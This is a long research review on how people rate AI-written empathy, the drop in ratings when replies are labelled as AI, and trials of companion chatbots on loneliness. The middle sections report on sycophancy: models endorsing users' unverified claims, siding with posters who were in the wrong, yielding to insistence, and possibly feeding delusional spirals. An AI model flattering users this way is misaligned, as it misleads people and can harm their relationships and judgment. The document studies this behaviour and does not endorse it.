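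AI's advantage doesn't extend to every part of empathy. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, 155 of the 641 participants weren't told who wrote the advice. They rated the AI advice 4.11 out of 5 for detecting the friend's emotional state, and the human advice 3.58. For seeming motivated to engage with the friend, the scores were 4.27 and 3.95.

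But when readers rated whether the author seemed to have experienced similar emotions or situations, the AI advice scored 3.30 and the human advice 3.47. Across the whole experiment, the difference on this question wasn't significant. Models rarely tell personal stories, which would help most on this question.

### The AI label effect

The AI label effect is the drop in perceived empathy when people are told that a message came from an AI. To measure it, researchers have to separate the effect of the text from the effect of who readers think wrote it. In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a complex situation they were dealing with and later received a reply written by either Bing Chat or another participant. The researchers told some participants who had really written their reply and misled the others. A total of 456 people rated the replies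 they received.

cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course, reanalyses the study's open data. Converting its results into points on the seven-point scales gives roughly these effects:

| What people rated | Gain if an AI wrote the reply | Loss if the label said AI | AI reply compared with human reply, both labelled truthfully |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How accurately the reply captured what they had said | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.36 higher |
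| How heard they felt | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 lower |
| How connected they felt to the responder | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.28 lower |

The last column subtracts the loss from the gain. This works because the label lowered ratings of AI and human texts by about the same amount. With truthful labels, people would have felt about equally heard by Bing Chat and by a stranger. The label lowered ratings least when the question was about the text and most when it was about the relationship.

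Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, found a similar pattern in nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote all the replies, but participants rated them as more empathic and supportive when told that a human had written them. The effect held across different reply lengths, delays and AI models.

In one of the nine studies, the AI wrote some replies that expressed understanding and others that expressed shared feeling or care. According to a Harvard summary, labeling the replies as AI-written barely changed ratings of the first kind but lowered ratings of the second, perhaps because people are willing to believe that a machine understands them but not that it cares.

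Rubin and colleagues found that the more people suspected AI had edited a supposedly human reply, the less empathic they rated it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), people rated advice labelled as human 0.27 standard deviations more empathic than advice labelled as AI. Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI did no better than advice labelled as AI alone.

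Festor and colleagues' first experiment found no significant effect of the label, so they present their results as a challenge to the label effect. But 288 of the original 931 participants couldn't correctly recall their instructions, and the researchers suspected that the labels had been too easy to miss. Among participants who could recall their instructions, the average rating on all four questions was lowest under the AI label, for both AI and human texts. This looks more like a small effect than none, although the eight comparisons aren't independent because the same people answered all four questions.

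In the second experiment, with 500 people, the label appeared on every page beside a picture of a person or a robot. The AI label now significantly lowered ratings of overall quality (3.60 against 3.91) and emotional empathy (3.08 against 3.41). The effects on the other two questions narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance. The AI texts still scored higher than the human ones on every question except emotional empathy.

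Outside observers can also prefer AI replies when they know an AI wrote them. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared replies across four experiments. They rated the AI replies as more compassionate than those of crisis responders, even when the researchers disclosed who wrote each reply. So labeling a reply as AI-written lowers its ratings, but often not by enough to cancel out the advantage of the text.

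### Live conversations

Liu and colleagues found low empathy ratings for chatbots in chats about a news article, which goes against the usual result. Participants had to say whether their partner "had genuine empathy", which encourages people to give a machine a low rating however well it writes. The chatbot's messages also began with "Bot:", so its identity was fairly obvious.

But the label can't be the only reason, because GPT-4o also gave the chatbots lower empathy scores without being told which speakers were chatbots. The chatbots' instructions may explain part of this. The chatbots were told to be highly empathic, but also to keep replies to two sentences at most and not to apologize too much. If someone said hi, they were supposed to ask about the article, not how the person was feeling. These rules removed much of what chatbots usually do to comfort people, and a news article gives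 them less to comfort anyone about.

Although participants did not find the conversations with chatbots very empathic, they rated them better overall than the conversations with people, and felt about as close to the chatbots as to the people.

Shi and colleagues tested live conversations about participants' own emotional experiences. They asked people whether they would rather talk to an AI or another participant, then assigned the partner at random. Everyone knew which kind of partner they had. After five minutes of messaging, 944 people rated the conversation.

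Among people who had wanted an AI, those who got one rated their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher than those who got a human. People who had wanted a human did not rate AI and human partners significantly differently on empathy, although those who got an AI were somewhat more satisfied. An automated judge rated the AI's replies equally empathic whether or not people had asked for an AI, which suggests the difference came from the readers.

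People who talked to a human gave similar ratings whether or not they had wanted one, so getting what they asked for probably doesn't explain the results by itself. A better explanation may be that people who chose an AI were already more receptive to it. Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people's partners but not their preferences, so the experiment can't show that choosing an AI makes it seem more empathic.

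### Choosing a person anyway

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose between decks marked "HUMAN" and "AI". In three of the four studies, people imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a deck, read a reply that really came from that source, and rated it. In the fourth study, people described six situations from their own lives and later received replies to up to two of them.

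| Study | People | Who wrote the human replies | Share of choices for a human | AI's lead in ratings, on a seven-point scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 152 | Five student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | The same assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 | Highly rated writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 | Online participants, one reply each | 58.4% | 0.26 |

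(The lead in the first study is for overall quality, and in the others for empathy.)

Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". The preference for humans is consistent but mild. In the first study, a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time, and 14% chose each source equally often. Some participants may have switched between decks out of curiosity, which would pull the average towards 50%.

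People also rated only the replies they had chosen to read. In the fourth study, each person read an AI reply to a problem for which they had wanted an AI, and a human reply to a different problem. The ratings therefore don't show how the same person would have judged an AI reply and a human reply to the same problem. It also isn't necessarily a paradox to want a slightly clumsier message from someone who can care about you.

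When Shi and colleagues offered a live chat, the preference reversed, with between 63% and 76% of participants in their three studies choosing the AI. They suggest that people worry more about being judged in a conversation than when they get a single written reply. Participants expected humans to be more supportive than AI but also more judgmental, and the difference in expected judgment was larger.

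The human on offer was also a stranger. At the start of a separate study of 981 people, Shi and colleagues asked whom participants would choose to discuss personal issues with, without specifying a stranger. This time 82% would choose a human and 25% an AI (people could choose both). The answers may reflect how people feel about friends or a therapist rather than strangers. But someone deciding whether to message ChatGPT at two in the morning may have nobody else to talk to.

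These preferences can change quickly. After the five-minute chats, 70% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human.

### Are AI replies just longer?

Ayers et al. (2023) found a much larger advantage for AI than most later studies did. Health professionals compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions with doctors' answers on Reddit. According to Quartz, they judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers to be empathetic or very empathetic, but only 4.6% of the doctors'. Lee and colleagues estimate the effect at about 1.6 standard deviations, roughly three times the average in the meta-analysis.

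ChatGPT's median answer was 211 words long, and the doctors' was 52. Quartz concludes that the advantage "came from the length", but this comparison can't establish that, because the doctors were also answering strangers for free in their own time and may have been trying more to inform than to comfort.

Length probably inflates the biggest gaps between AI and human replies, but studies that control for it still find an advantage for AI. Yin and colleagues matched Bing Chat's replies to the median length of the human ones, and the AI text still made people feel more heard, by about 0.44 standard deviations. Lee and colleagues asked both the models and a research assistant trained in psychology for 100 to 150 words. Their raters found the AI replies more empathic, though one research assistant is a narrow sample of human writers, and models often exceed word limits.

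### Do people try hard enough?

AI's lead in the ratings depends a good deal on who writes the human replies. Wenger and colleagues' research assistants each wrote 40 replies, two for each of 20 invented situations, and AI led them by more than 0.8 points. Its lead fell to about 0.2 against the selected writers and crisis responders, and was only slightly larger against people who each wrote a single reply to a real person. The situations also changed, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the writers, but people who write 40 sympathetic replies probably tire a little by the end.

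However, trying harder may not be enough. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which giving people an incentive to write better replies didn't narrow the gap.

Readers may also see effort where there was none. In all four of Wenger and colleagues' studies, people thought more effort had gone into the AI replies than the human ones, and they rated replies that seemed effortful as more empathic. Some may have answered as if the AI were a person, while others may have taken a detailed, attentive reply as a sign of work, as it usually would be from a friend. If so, readers could give the replies less credit after learning that thousands of others get much the same one, but these studies didn't test that.

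### Is it the template?

Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that AI replies score well because models have learned a well-liked template and use it consistently. In the Association for Psychological Science's article on AI and empathy, the psychologist Mark Thornton also compares a model's reply to the average of many people's guesses, which is often better than most of the individual guesses because their errors cancel out. On this view, averaging could make chatbots' comfort both good and predictable, because it removes unusual remarks along with clumsy ones.

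The evidence for the template is indirect. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, Bing Chat offered more emotional support than the human writers but fewer practical suggestions. Its replies still made people feel more heard, so validation and paraphrasing may matter more than completing the sequence with advice.

Festor and colleagues' results suggest that AI can get high ratings without sounding like a typical chatbot. Their AI texts came from a model told to sound human, and the researchers kept the 50 that earlier readers had found most convincing. They didn't check whether these texts were less formulaic than usual, but if they were, AI texts don't need the standard template to be rated highly.

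These experiments compared AI replies with human ones, or one label with another. AI and human replies differ in many ways besides the order of their tactics, and none of the experiments compared replies that follow the template with otherwise similar replies that don't.

### From one rating to daily use

None of these experiments tested how people react to receiving the same kind of comfort repeatedly, or to learning that others are getting nearly the same words. The closest are the studies of labels and suspected AI editing, which show that beliefs about a message's origin can change how empathic it seems. But a reader could accept that a machine wrote a message and still be disappointed to learn that it was a stock one.

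One-off ratings also don't capture the effect of repetition. "It makes sense that you feel this way" may seem thoughtful at first and automatic a week later. In that case, even an accurate rating of the first impression would be a poor guide to the later one.

Lee and colleagues showed each rater six replies to each of seven or eight posts, or 42 to 48 replies in about 20 to 25 minutes. Models wrote five of every six. Comparing the early ratings with the late ones would be an easy first check on whether people rate the formula lower as it repeats. But the replies were addressed to strangers, and reading 40 of them in a row is different from receiving one a day when something has gone wrong.

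Observers can also rate a message highly because it sounds kind, without following its advice or going back to the same chatbot the next evening. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that people in acute need of empathy might respond differently. Experiments in which people brought their own problems are better in this respect, but they usually ended after one reply or a few minutes of chat. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger describes the effect of interacting with the same AI over time as an open question.

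The error could go in either direction. Regular users might find the replies emptier than first-time raters do, because they see them repeated. But most regular users chose to talk to a chatbot, and in Shi and colleagues' experiments, people who chose an AI were the ones who rated it above a human. An average that includes people who would never confide in a machine may therefore underestimate how empathic a chatbot seems to those who do.

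## When validation becomes agreement

A reply can earn a high empathy rating while agreeing with something false or encouraging a bad decision. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their sister skipped their birthday dinner to punish them, that they feel awful, and that they're never speaking to her again. Two replies could comfort this person in the same words and still push them in opposite directions:

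| What the person wrote | A reply that accepts the feeling | A reply that also agrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They feel awful | "Of course you're hurt. You wanted her there." | "Of course you're hurt. You wanted her there." |
| The sister did it to punish them | "Do you know yet why she didn't come?" | "She clearly wanted to punish you." |
| They're never speaking to her again | "It might help to hear from her before you decide." | "You're right to cut her off." |

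The second reply states a guess about the sister's motives as fact and approves a plan that could end the relationship. Chi and colleagues call this endorsement and score it separately from soothing. Endorsement covers stating uncertain motives or outcomes as fact, agreeing with the user about who is to blame, and describing the emotion in stronger terms than the user did. Each of these appeared in 19% to 40% of GPT-5.6 Luna's replies to Reddit posts, far less often than the soothing moves.

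Endorsement is sometimes appropriate. A user who says their sister is being cruel may be right, and then it helps to hear someone say so. But a chatbot usually has only the user's account of what happened.

It isn't always clear whether an ordinary phrase expresses validation or agreement. Gueorguieva and colleagues count "You're not overreacting" as validation, but whether it is true depends on what happened. Counts of validation therefore probably include some agreement.

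### How a habit could spread

The models in the template studies validated the user in about nine out of ten replies. Validation that frequent can't depend much on whether the user is right, so the same models may also validate false beliefs and bad plans.

One way this could happen is that users take more from a phrase than it strictly means, since "that makes sense" could refer to the hurt or to the theory about the sister. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people often took even neutral replies as approval.

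The model may also learn to agree with users. People who are being kind often avoid contradicting each other, so warm wording and agreement tend to occur together in the text models learn from. Training that strengthens one could strengthen the other.

Chi and colleagues' results count somewhat against this second route. Across 8,930 replies, the correlation between soothing and endorsing was only 0.04, so more comforting replies were hardly more likely to take the user's side. But those replies all came from one finished model, so they don't show what happens when a developer makes a model warmer.

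### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They told GPT-4o to make the chatbot's replies warmer in 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared, while keeping the facts the same. They then trained five models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies.

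Before and after this training, the models answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The warm models made more errors on all four tasks, and the gap depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
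| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong answer that the user believed | 11.0 |
| A wrong answer and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference. The result for sadness matters most here, because people who want comfort are often sad. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models in the harder conditions.)

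Warm models made about seven points more errors even when the user offered no answer, so only about four points of the 11-point gap when users offered a wrong answer reflect extra agreement. Some of the other errors seem to come from avoiding discouraging answers. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack (it can't), a warm model might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's page on the study.

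Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). These models did about as well as the originals or better, so something about the warm replies seems to have caused the errors. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but the average gap was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

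The warm rewrites combined empathy, informal wording, words like "we" and validating language, so the experiment can't show the effect of validation alone. It also used questions whose answers could be looked up, unlike the question of whether the sister meant to punish anyone. However, Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice.

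### Was it the warmth?

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) blames the training data more than the tone. The team rebuilt the experiment with 15,870 conversations and three small models, and added a control that Ibrahim and colleagues hadn't used, in which models trained on the original replies without any rewriting. Averaging the three models' scores on the question sets that both teams used gives these results:

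| Questions | Correct before training | After training on the original replies | After training on warm rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| General knowledge | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medicine | 64% | 59% | 59% |

The models became less accurate whether or not the old chats were rewritten in a warmer tone, and the warm rewrites did no extra harm. Training on many old chats can evidently reduce a model's accuracy whatever their tone.

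This doesn't explain away the earlier result, because Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models trained on the same conversations as the warm ones and kept their accuracy. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues may also have missed an effect of warmth. They used about ten times as many conversations, so general damage from the training could have hidden a smaller effect of tone. Two of their three question sets were multiple choice, which gives a model little opportunity to soften its answer. Warmth can probably reduce accuracy, but how much depends on how a developer adds it, and neither experiment shows that the loss is unavoidable.

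### Agreement in personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues studied how often models approve of what a person has done, a kind of agreement that matters more to someone seeking comfort. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

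One person had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The Decoder reports that the top Reddit answer explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o told the person they weren't in the wrong and called their intention to clean up "commendable".

The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people to test the effects of such replies. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict of this kind and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. On seven-point scales, those who read the supportive reply rated themselves 1.5 to 2 points more in the right and 1 to 1.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

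In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. The effects were smaller but in the same direction, at about 1 point for feeling in the right and 0.5 for willingness to repair. In letters to the other person in the conflict, half of the participants who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

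When replies agreed with them, people rated the quality 9% to 15% higher, trusted the model's abilities and integrity 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return with a similar question. Some described a model that had merely agreed with them as "objective" or "honest".

In one of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues also tested the effect of warmth separately from agreement by writing each reply in two styles, one friendly and human-like and the other neutral and machine-like. The style had no significant effect on whether people felt in the right or wanted to make amends. A neutral reply that took their side influenced them about as much as a friendly one, so making chatbots less friendly probably wouldn't solve this problem.

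These results compare agreement with disapproval, with no neutral condition, so it isn't clear how much the agreement made people surer of themselves and how much the criticism made them doubt. Repairing a relationship also isn't always right, and some people in the live chats may have had good reason to be angry. Finally, people only stated their intentions after one conversation, which doesn't show whether anyone's relationship got worse.

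Agreement also seems to affect political opinions. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people, using four models and four political topics. They conclude that sycophantic chatbots may create "echo chambers" that make people's views more extreme and increase their overconfidence. According to PsyPost's report on the study, people enjoyed the conversations because of the validation. The experiments covered politics rather than personal troubles, but a user who is certain about a sister's motives could become surer in the same way.

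### Delusional spirals

In the worst cases, agreement may help a delusion grow. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes how a user proposes a hunch, the chatbot affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the chatbot also affirms. The article reports on a mathematical model in which even a user who updates beliefs perfectly rationally can fall into this loop.

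A user who misjudges how readily a chatbot agrees can become too confident in her own ideas. Suppose she gives her hunch a 20% chance of being right and assumes the chatbot is three times as likely to agree with a right idea as with a wrong one. Each agreement then triples the odds in her mind, so three agreements raise them from 1:4 to 27:4, or 87%. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not she was right, its agreement told her nothing about the hunch, and she should still be at 20%.

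Cheng and colleagues cite incidents linking sycophantic AI to delusions, self-harm and suicide. These incidents are a good reason to take the loop seriously, but they can't show how common it is or whether the delusions began before the conversations.

### What ordinary raters miss

Developers could use preference training to reduce endorsement if raters scored it lower, but raters may not notice it. Chi and colleagues asked 94 American adults to read a Reddit post and three replies to it, and to label the supportive moves in each reply. About three people rated each reply. Two raters with clinical training had labeled 60 of the same replies and agreed on 30 instances of endorsement. The ordinary raters, by majority vote, identified 18 of these.

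With only 30 cases, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 42% to 75%. The clinically trained raters also didn't agree closely with each other on endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.80 for soothing. The 30 cases are the ones they both spotted, so they are probably among the clearer ones, and ordinary raters still missed two in five.

The same people rated replies written in the role of a friend about as helpful as those written in the role of a therapist (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), although the friend role produced more endorsement. This is only weak evidence that raters don't care about endorsement. In the full set of replies, GPT-5.6 Luna treated a user's guess as fact only 13 percentage points more often in the friend role than in the therapist role. Most pairs of replies would therefore have differed little in this respect, so endorsement would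 have had little effect on the helpfulness scores even if raters cared about it.

Still, raters won't penalise endorsement they don't notice, so training on their scores would do nothing to remove it. Cheng and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to replies that took their side, which suggests that a developer who trains on ratings from people discussing their own conflicts may even be rewarding agreement. Clinically trained raters would help, but they agreed only modestly with each other, which suggests that they would first need clearer rules about what counts as endorsement.

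### Keeping the warmth and dropping the agreement

A chatbot should still validate feelings, because correcting someone while ignoring their distress also fails them. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of psychological research in which good support means recognising what a person feels without agreeing with their mistakes.

Instructions can make a chatbot's replies more soothing without making it agree with the user more. In Chi and colleagues' study, the therapist and friend roles both made replies more soothing, but the therapist role slightly reduced endorsement while the friend role increased it. Companion chatbots usually play a role closer to a friend's, so they may be more likely to take the user's side, though the study didn't test any.

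Training can also target agreement directly. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues trained models on replies that were warm for emotional support, direct for maths, and firm when a user was seeking agreement. On a test that invites models to adopt the user's opinion, this raised the share of answers in which Llama resisted from 3.7% to 9.6%, while a uniformly warm version of the training left it at 3.7%. Even with the improvement, Llama still went along with the user more than 90% of the time.

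*FIGS* gives the best picture of current models. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight of them in 500 conversations. Another model played the user, who pressed for agreement or shared something painful over five messages. An automated judge scored sycophancy and validation separately. For validation, it ignored the warm words and checked whether the rest still responded to the person, so a stock "I'm so sorry you're going through this" on top of a generic answer would fail.

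With ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test for it. Seven of the eight failed on validation in at most 5.5% of the conversations designed for that. Grok 4.6 was the exception, with the least sycophancy and by far the most failures of validation (26%). The researchers then tried two other sets of instructions, one that put accuracy first and one that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. Results for two of the models show the trade-off:

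| Model and type of failure | Ordinary instructions | Accuracy first | Accuracy and warmth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | 64% | 7% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, validation | 5.5% | 42% | Under 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, validation | 0.9% | 15.5% | Under 1% |

Current models can therefore be much less sycophantic without becoming cold, but the colder instructions still reduce sycophancy more. Of the sycophantic failures, 94% came after the first reply, so studies of single replies would miss most of them. The most common failure was giving in to a user who had insisted without offering new evidence.

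Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the balanced instructions by hand against the same rules that the judge applied, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere. They also made the conversations difficult on purpose. If DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one of two versions of a scenario, they kept that one. DeepSeek was one of the eight models they tested, so its failure rate may be too high compared with the others. The failure rates are useful for comparing instructions and most of the models, but they don't show how often chatbots fail in everyday conversations.

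## What trials lasting weeks found

Most of the experiments on perceived empathy and agreement ended within minutes. Other researchers randomly assigned people to different chatbots, or to another activity, and followed them for one to six weeks. In these trials, people felt less lonely right after talking to a warm chatbot, but there is little sign that they were better off by the end. A warmer chatbot also left people sadder when the conversations stopped.

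### Relief right after a chat

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence of relief. In one experiment, participants spent 15 minutes on a single activity and rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers told some participants that the chatbot, Jessie, was human, and excluded those who didn't believe it.

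| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talking to Jessie, presented as an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to Jessie, presented as a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Talking to Jessie helped about as much as talking to another participant. The drop after YouTube wasn't statistically significant, but a group of 37 people is too small to rule out a real drop.

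De Freitas and colleagues then ran a week-long trial, which 676 people completed. Some talked to a newer version of Jessie for 15 minutes a day, while the others only reported how lonely they were. The Jessie users' loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after. Their scores after chatting were significantly lower than the other group's on four of the seven days.

This comparison favours the chatbot because its users had just finished a conversation, while the other group was measured at an ordinary moment. Jessie's users don't seem to have been less lonely when they came back the next day, which is a better test of lasting relief. Over the week, they averaged 36.6 before their chats, while the group without a chatbot scored 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth.

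In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues looked at why Jessie helped. They had 1,381 people spend 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. Jessie, which was caring and friendly, lowered loneliness by 8.7 points. An assistant instructed to help without showing emotion lowered it by 2.1 points. A chatbot that could do only arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar made no significant difference.

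People also rated how heard they felt, meaning how far they felt the chatbot had received what they said with attention, empathy and respect. Jessie scored 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. In the researchers' statistical model, feeling heard accounted for 6.1 points of Jessie's 6.6-point advantage over the assistant. But people gave both ratings after the chat, so those who already felt better may have rated Jessie more generously.

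The experiment is good evidence that a warm chatbot relieves loneliness more than a curt one, at least for a few minutes. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, because Jessie also had a name and appeared to be "writing", while every message from the assistant was labelled as AI-generated.

### Chatbots against strangers, journals and word games

Two longer trials gave the comparison group something to do each day, and neither found that the chatbot helped more overall. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) followed 296 first-semester university students for two weeks. Each day they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote a brief journal entry.

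UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a peer became less lonely, and that those who texted the chatbot, Sam, did no better than those who kept a journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% in the peer group.

Li had based Sam's replies on research about what makes relationships work, so they weren't cold. The peers may have helped more because a fellow first-year student goes to the same parties and can become a friend, rather than because they wrote better messages. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 100 students, which is too few to detect a small benefit from Sam.

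*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or playing word games. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, although people who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives. The result is evidence against large benefits, and against the fear that three weeks with a companion chatbot will damage most people's friendships.

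A six-week study had a more positive result. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), students who used a wellness-oriented companion improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students who didn't get the app. That comparison can't show whether the companionship or the wellness content helped.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, who asked 981 adults to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral professional voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice.

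They also assigned the type of conversation. Some people received a personal prompt each day, such as one asking them to reflect on what they were most grateful for. Others received a non-personal prompt, such as one about how historical events shaped modern technology. The rest could talk about anything.

The table shows the main regression results. A positive number means more of what the column measures, and a dash means Fang and colleagues report no significant difference.

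| Comparison | Loneliness | Time with people | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | – | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal instead of open-ended topics | +0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day (not assigned) | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The assigned conditions made very little difference, at most about a tenth of a point on scales that run from 1 to 4 or 5. Most people were also barely dependent at the start, averaging 1.45 out of 5. Fang and colleagues took that starting measurement after a week of use, so they may have missed attachment that formed in the first few days.

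Even these small differences aren't purely the result of random assignment, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for how long people chatted, which the assigned condition had affected. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day by text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. The adjustment therefore compares someone who typed for six minutes a day, and was keener than most text users, with a typical user of the engaging voice. If keen users tend to become more dependent, the adjustment makes text look worse than it is.

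For topics, the bias should go in the opposite direction. People with personal prompts chatted for less time than people who could discuss anything (5.1 minutes against 6.0), so the adjustment should make personal conversations look worse. People with personal prompts still showed slightly less dependence, which makes that result more believable.

The researchers didn't assign people to chat for longer or shorter, so the last row of the table shows only an association. Fang and colleagues allowed for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened to them later. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more as a result. Longer chats may also have made people lonelier, and the trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

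On average, participants' loneliness and the time they spent with other people both fell slightly during the month. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The trial isn't good evidence that validating users' feelings makes them dependent, because two comparisons within it conflict. ChatGPT validated users' feelings in about 15% of its text messages, compared with 9% in the neutral voice and 11% in the engaging one, and text users were the most dependent for a given amount of chatting. But text differs from voice in other ways, such as letting people discuss their problems in public without being overheard. Emotional language was also more common in personal conversations than in open-ended ones, yet dependence was lower in the personal ones.

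People who trusted the chatbot more at the end of the month were also more dependent on it. Fang and colleagues measured both at the same time, so trust could have led to dependence or dependence to trust.

### A shift in whom people turn to

Shi and colleagues used the same trial to test whether using ChatGPT for a month changed whom people would choose to talk to about personal issues. People could choose an AI, a human, both or neither.

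| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI, before and after | Change in share who would choose a human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | −10.3 points |
| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | −5.4 points |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | −1.5 points |

Talking to ChatGPT about personal matters made people more willing to do it again. This finding is firmer than the dependence results, because Shi and colleagues compared the randomly assigned topics without adjusting for time spent chatting. They didn't track whether anyone confided less in friends.

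The personal group moved furthest towards AI in this analysis, but Fang and colleagues found that it was less emotionally dependent than the open-ended group. Both results can be true, because a person can decide that ChatGPT is good for talking through a problem without being upset when it's unavailable.

Shi and colleagues also found that validation predicted the shift. The odds of choosing an AI afterwards roughly doubled for each additional standard deviation of validation in a person's chats. But 12 of the 13 behaviours they examined also predicted the shift, including how much users disclosed about their own feelings. People who had more emotional conversations received more validation, so the analysis can't show that the validation itself changed their minds.

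### Making a chatbot seek a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing warmth directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The team, mostly from AISI and the University of Oxford, used a steering vector, which is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations while it writes. Adding their vector to Llama 3.1 made it friendlier, more personal and more likely to claim feelings and experiences of its own. Subtracting the vector made the model formal and distant. They made five versions of the model, one with the full vector added, one with half added, one without the vector, one with half subtracted and one with the full vector subtracted.

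In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to emotional topics or policy debates, and to a model with or without memory of earlier chats. AISI's survey figures on emotional use come from the same people. The table compares the two warm versions with the two distant ones.

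| Measure | Warm versions compared with distant ones | Change over the month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How engaging the chats were (0–100) | 7.4 points higher | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Feeling understood and connected (0–100) | 10.3 points higher | Fell in both groups, faster in the warm one |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over (0–100) | 6.0 points higher | Rose in both groups, faster in the warm one |
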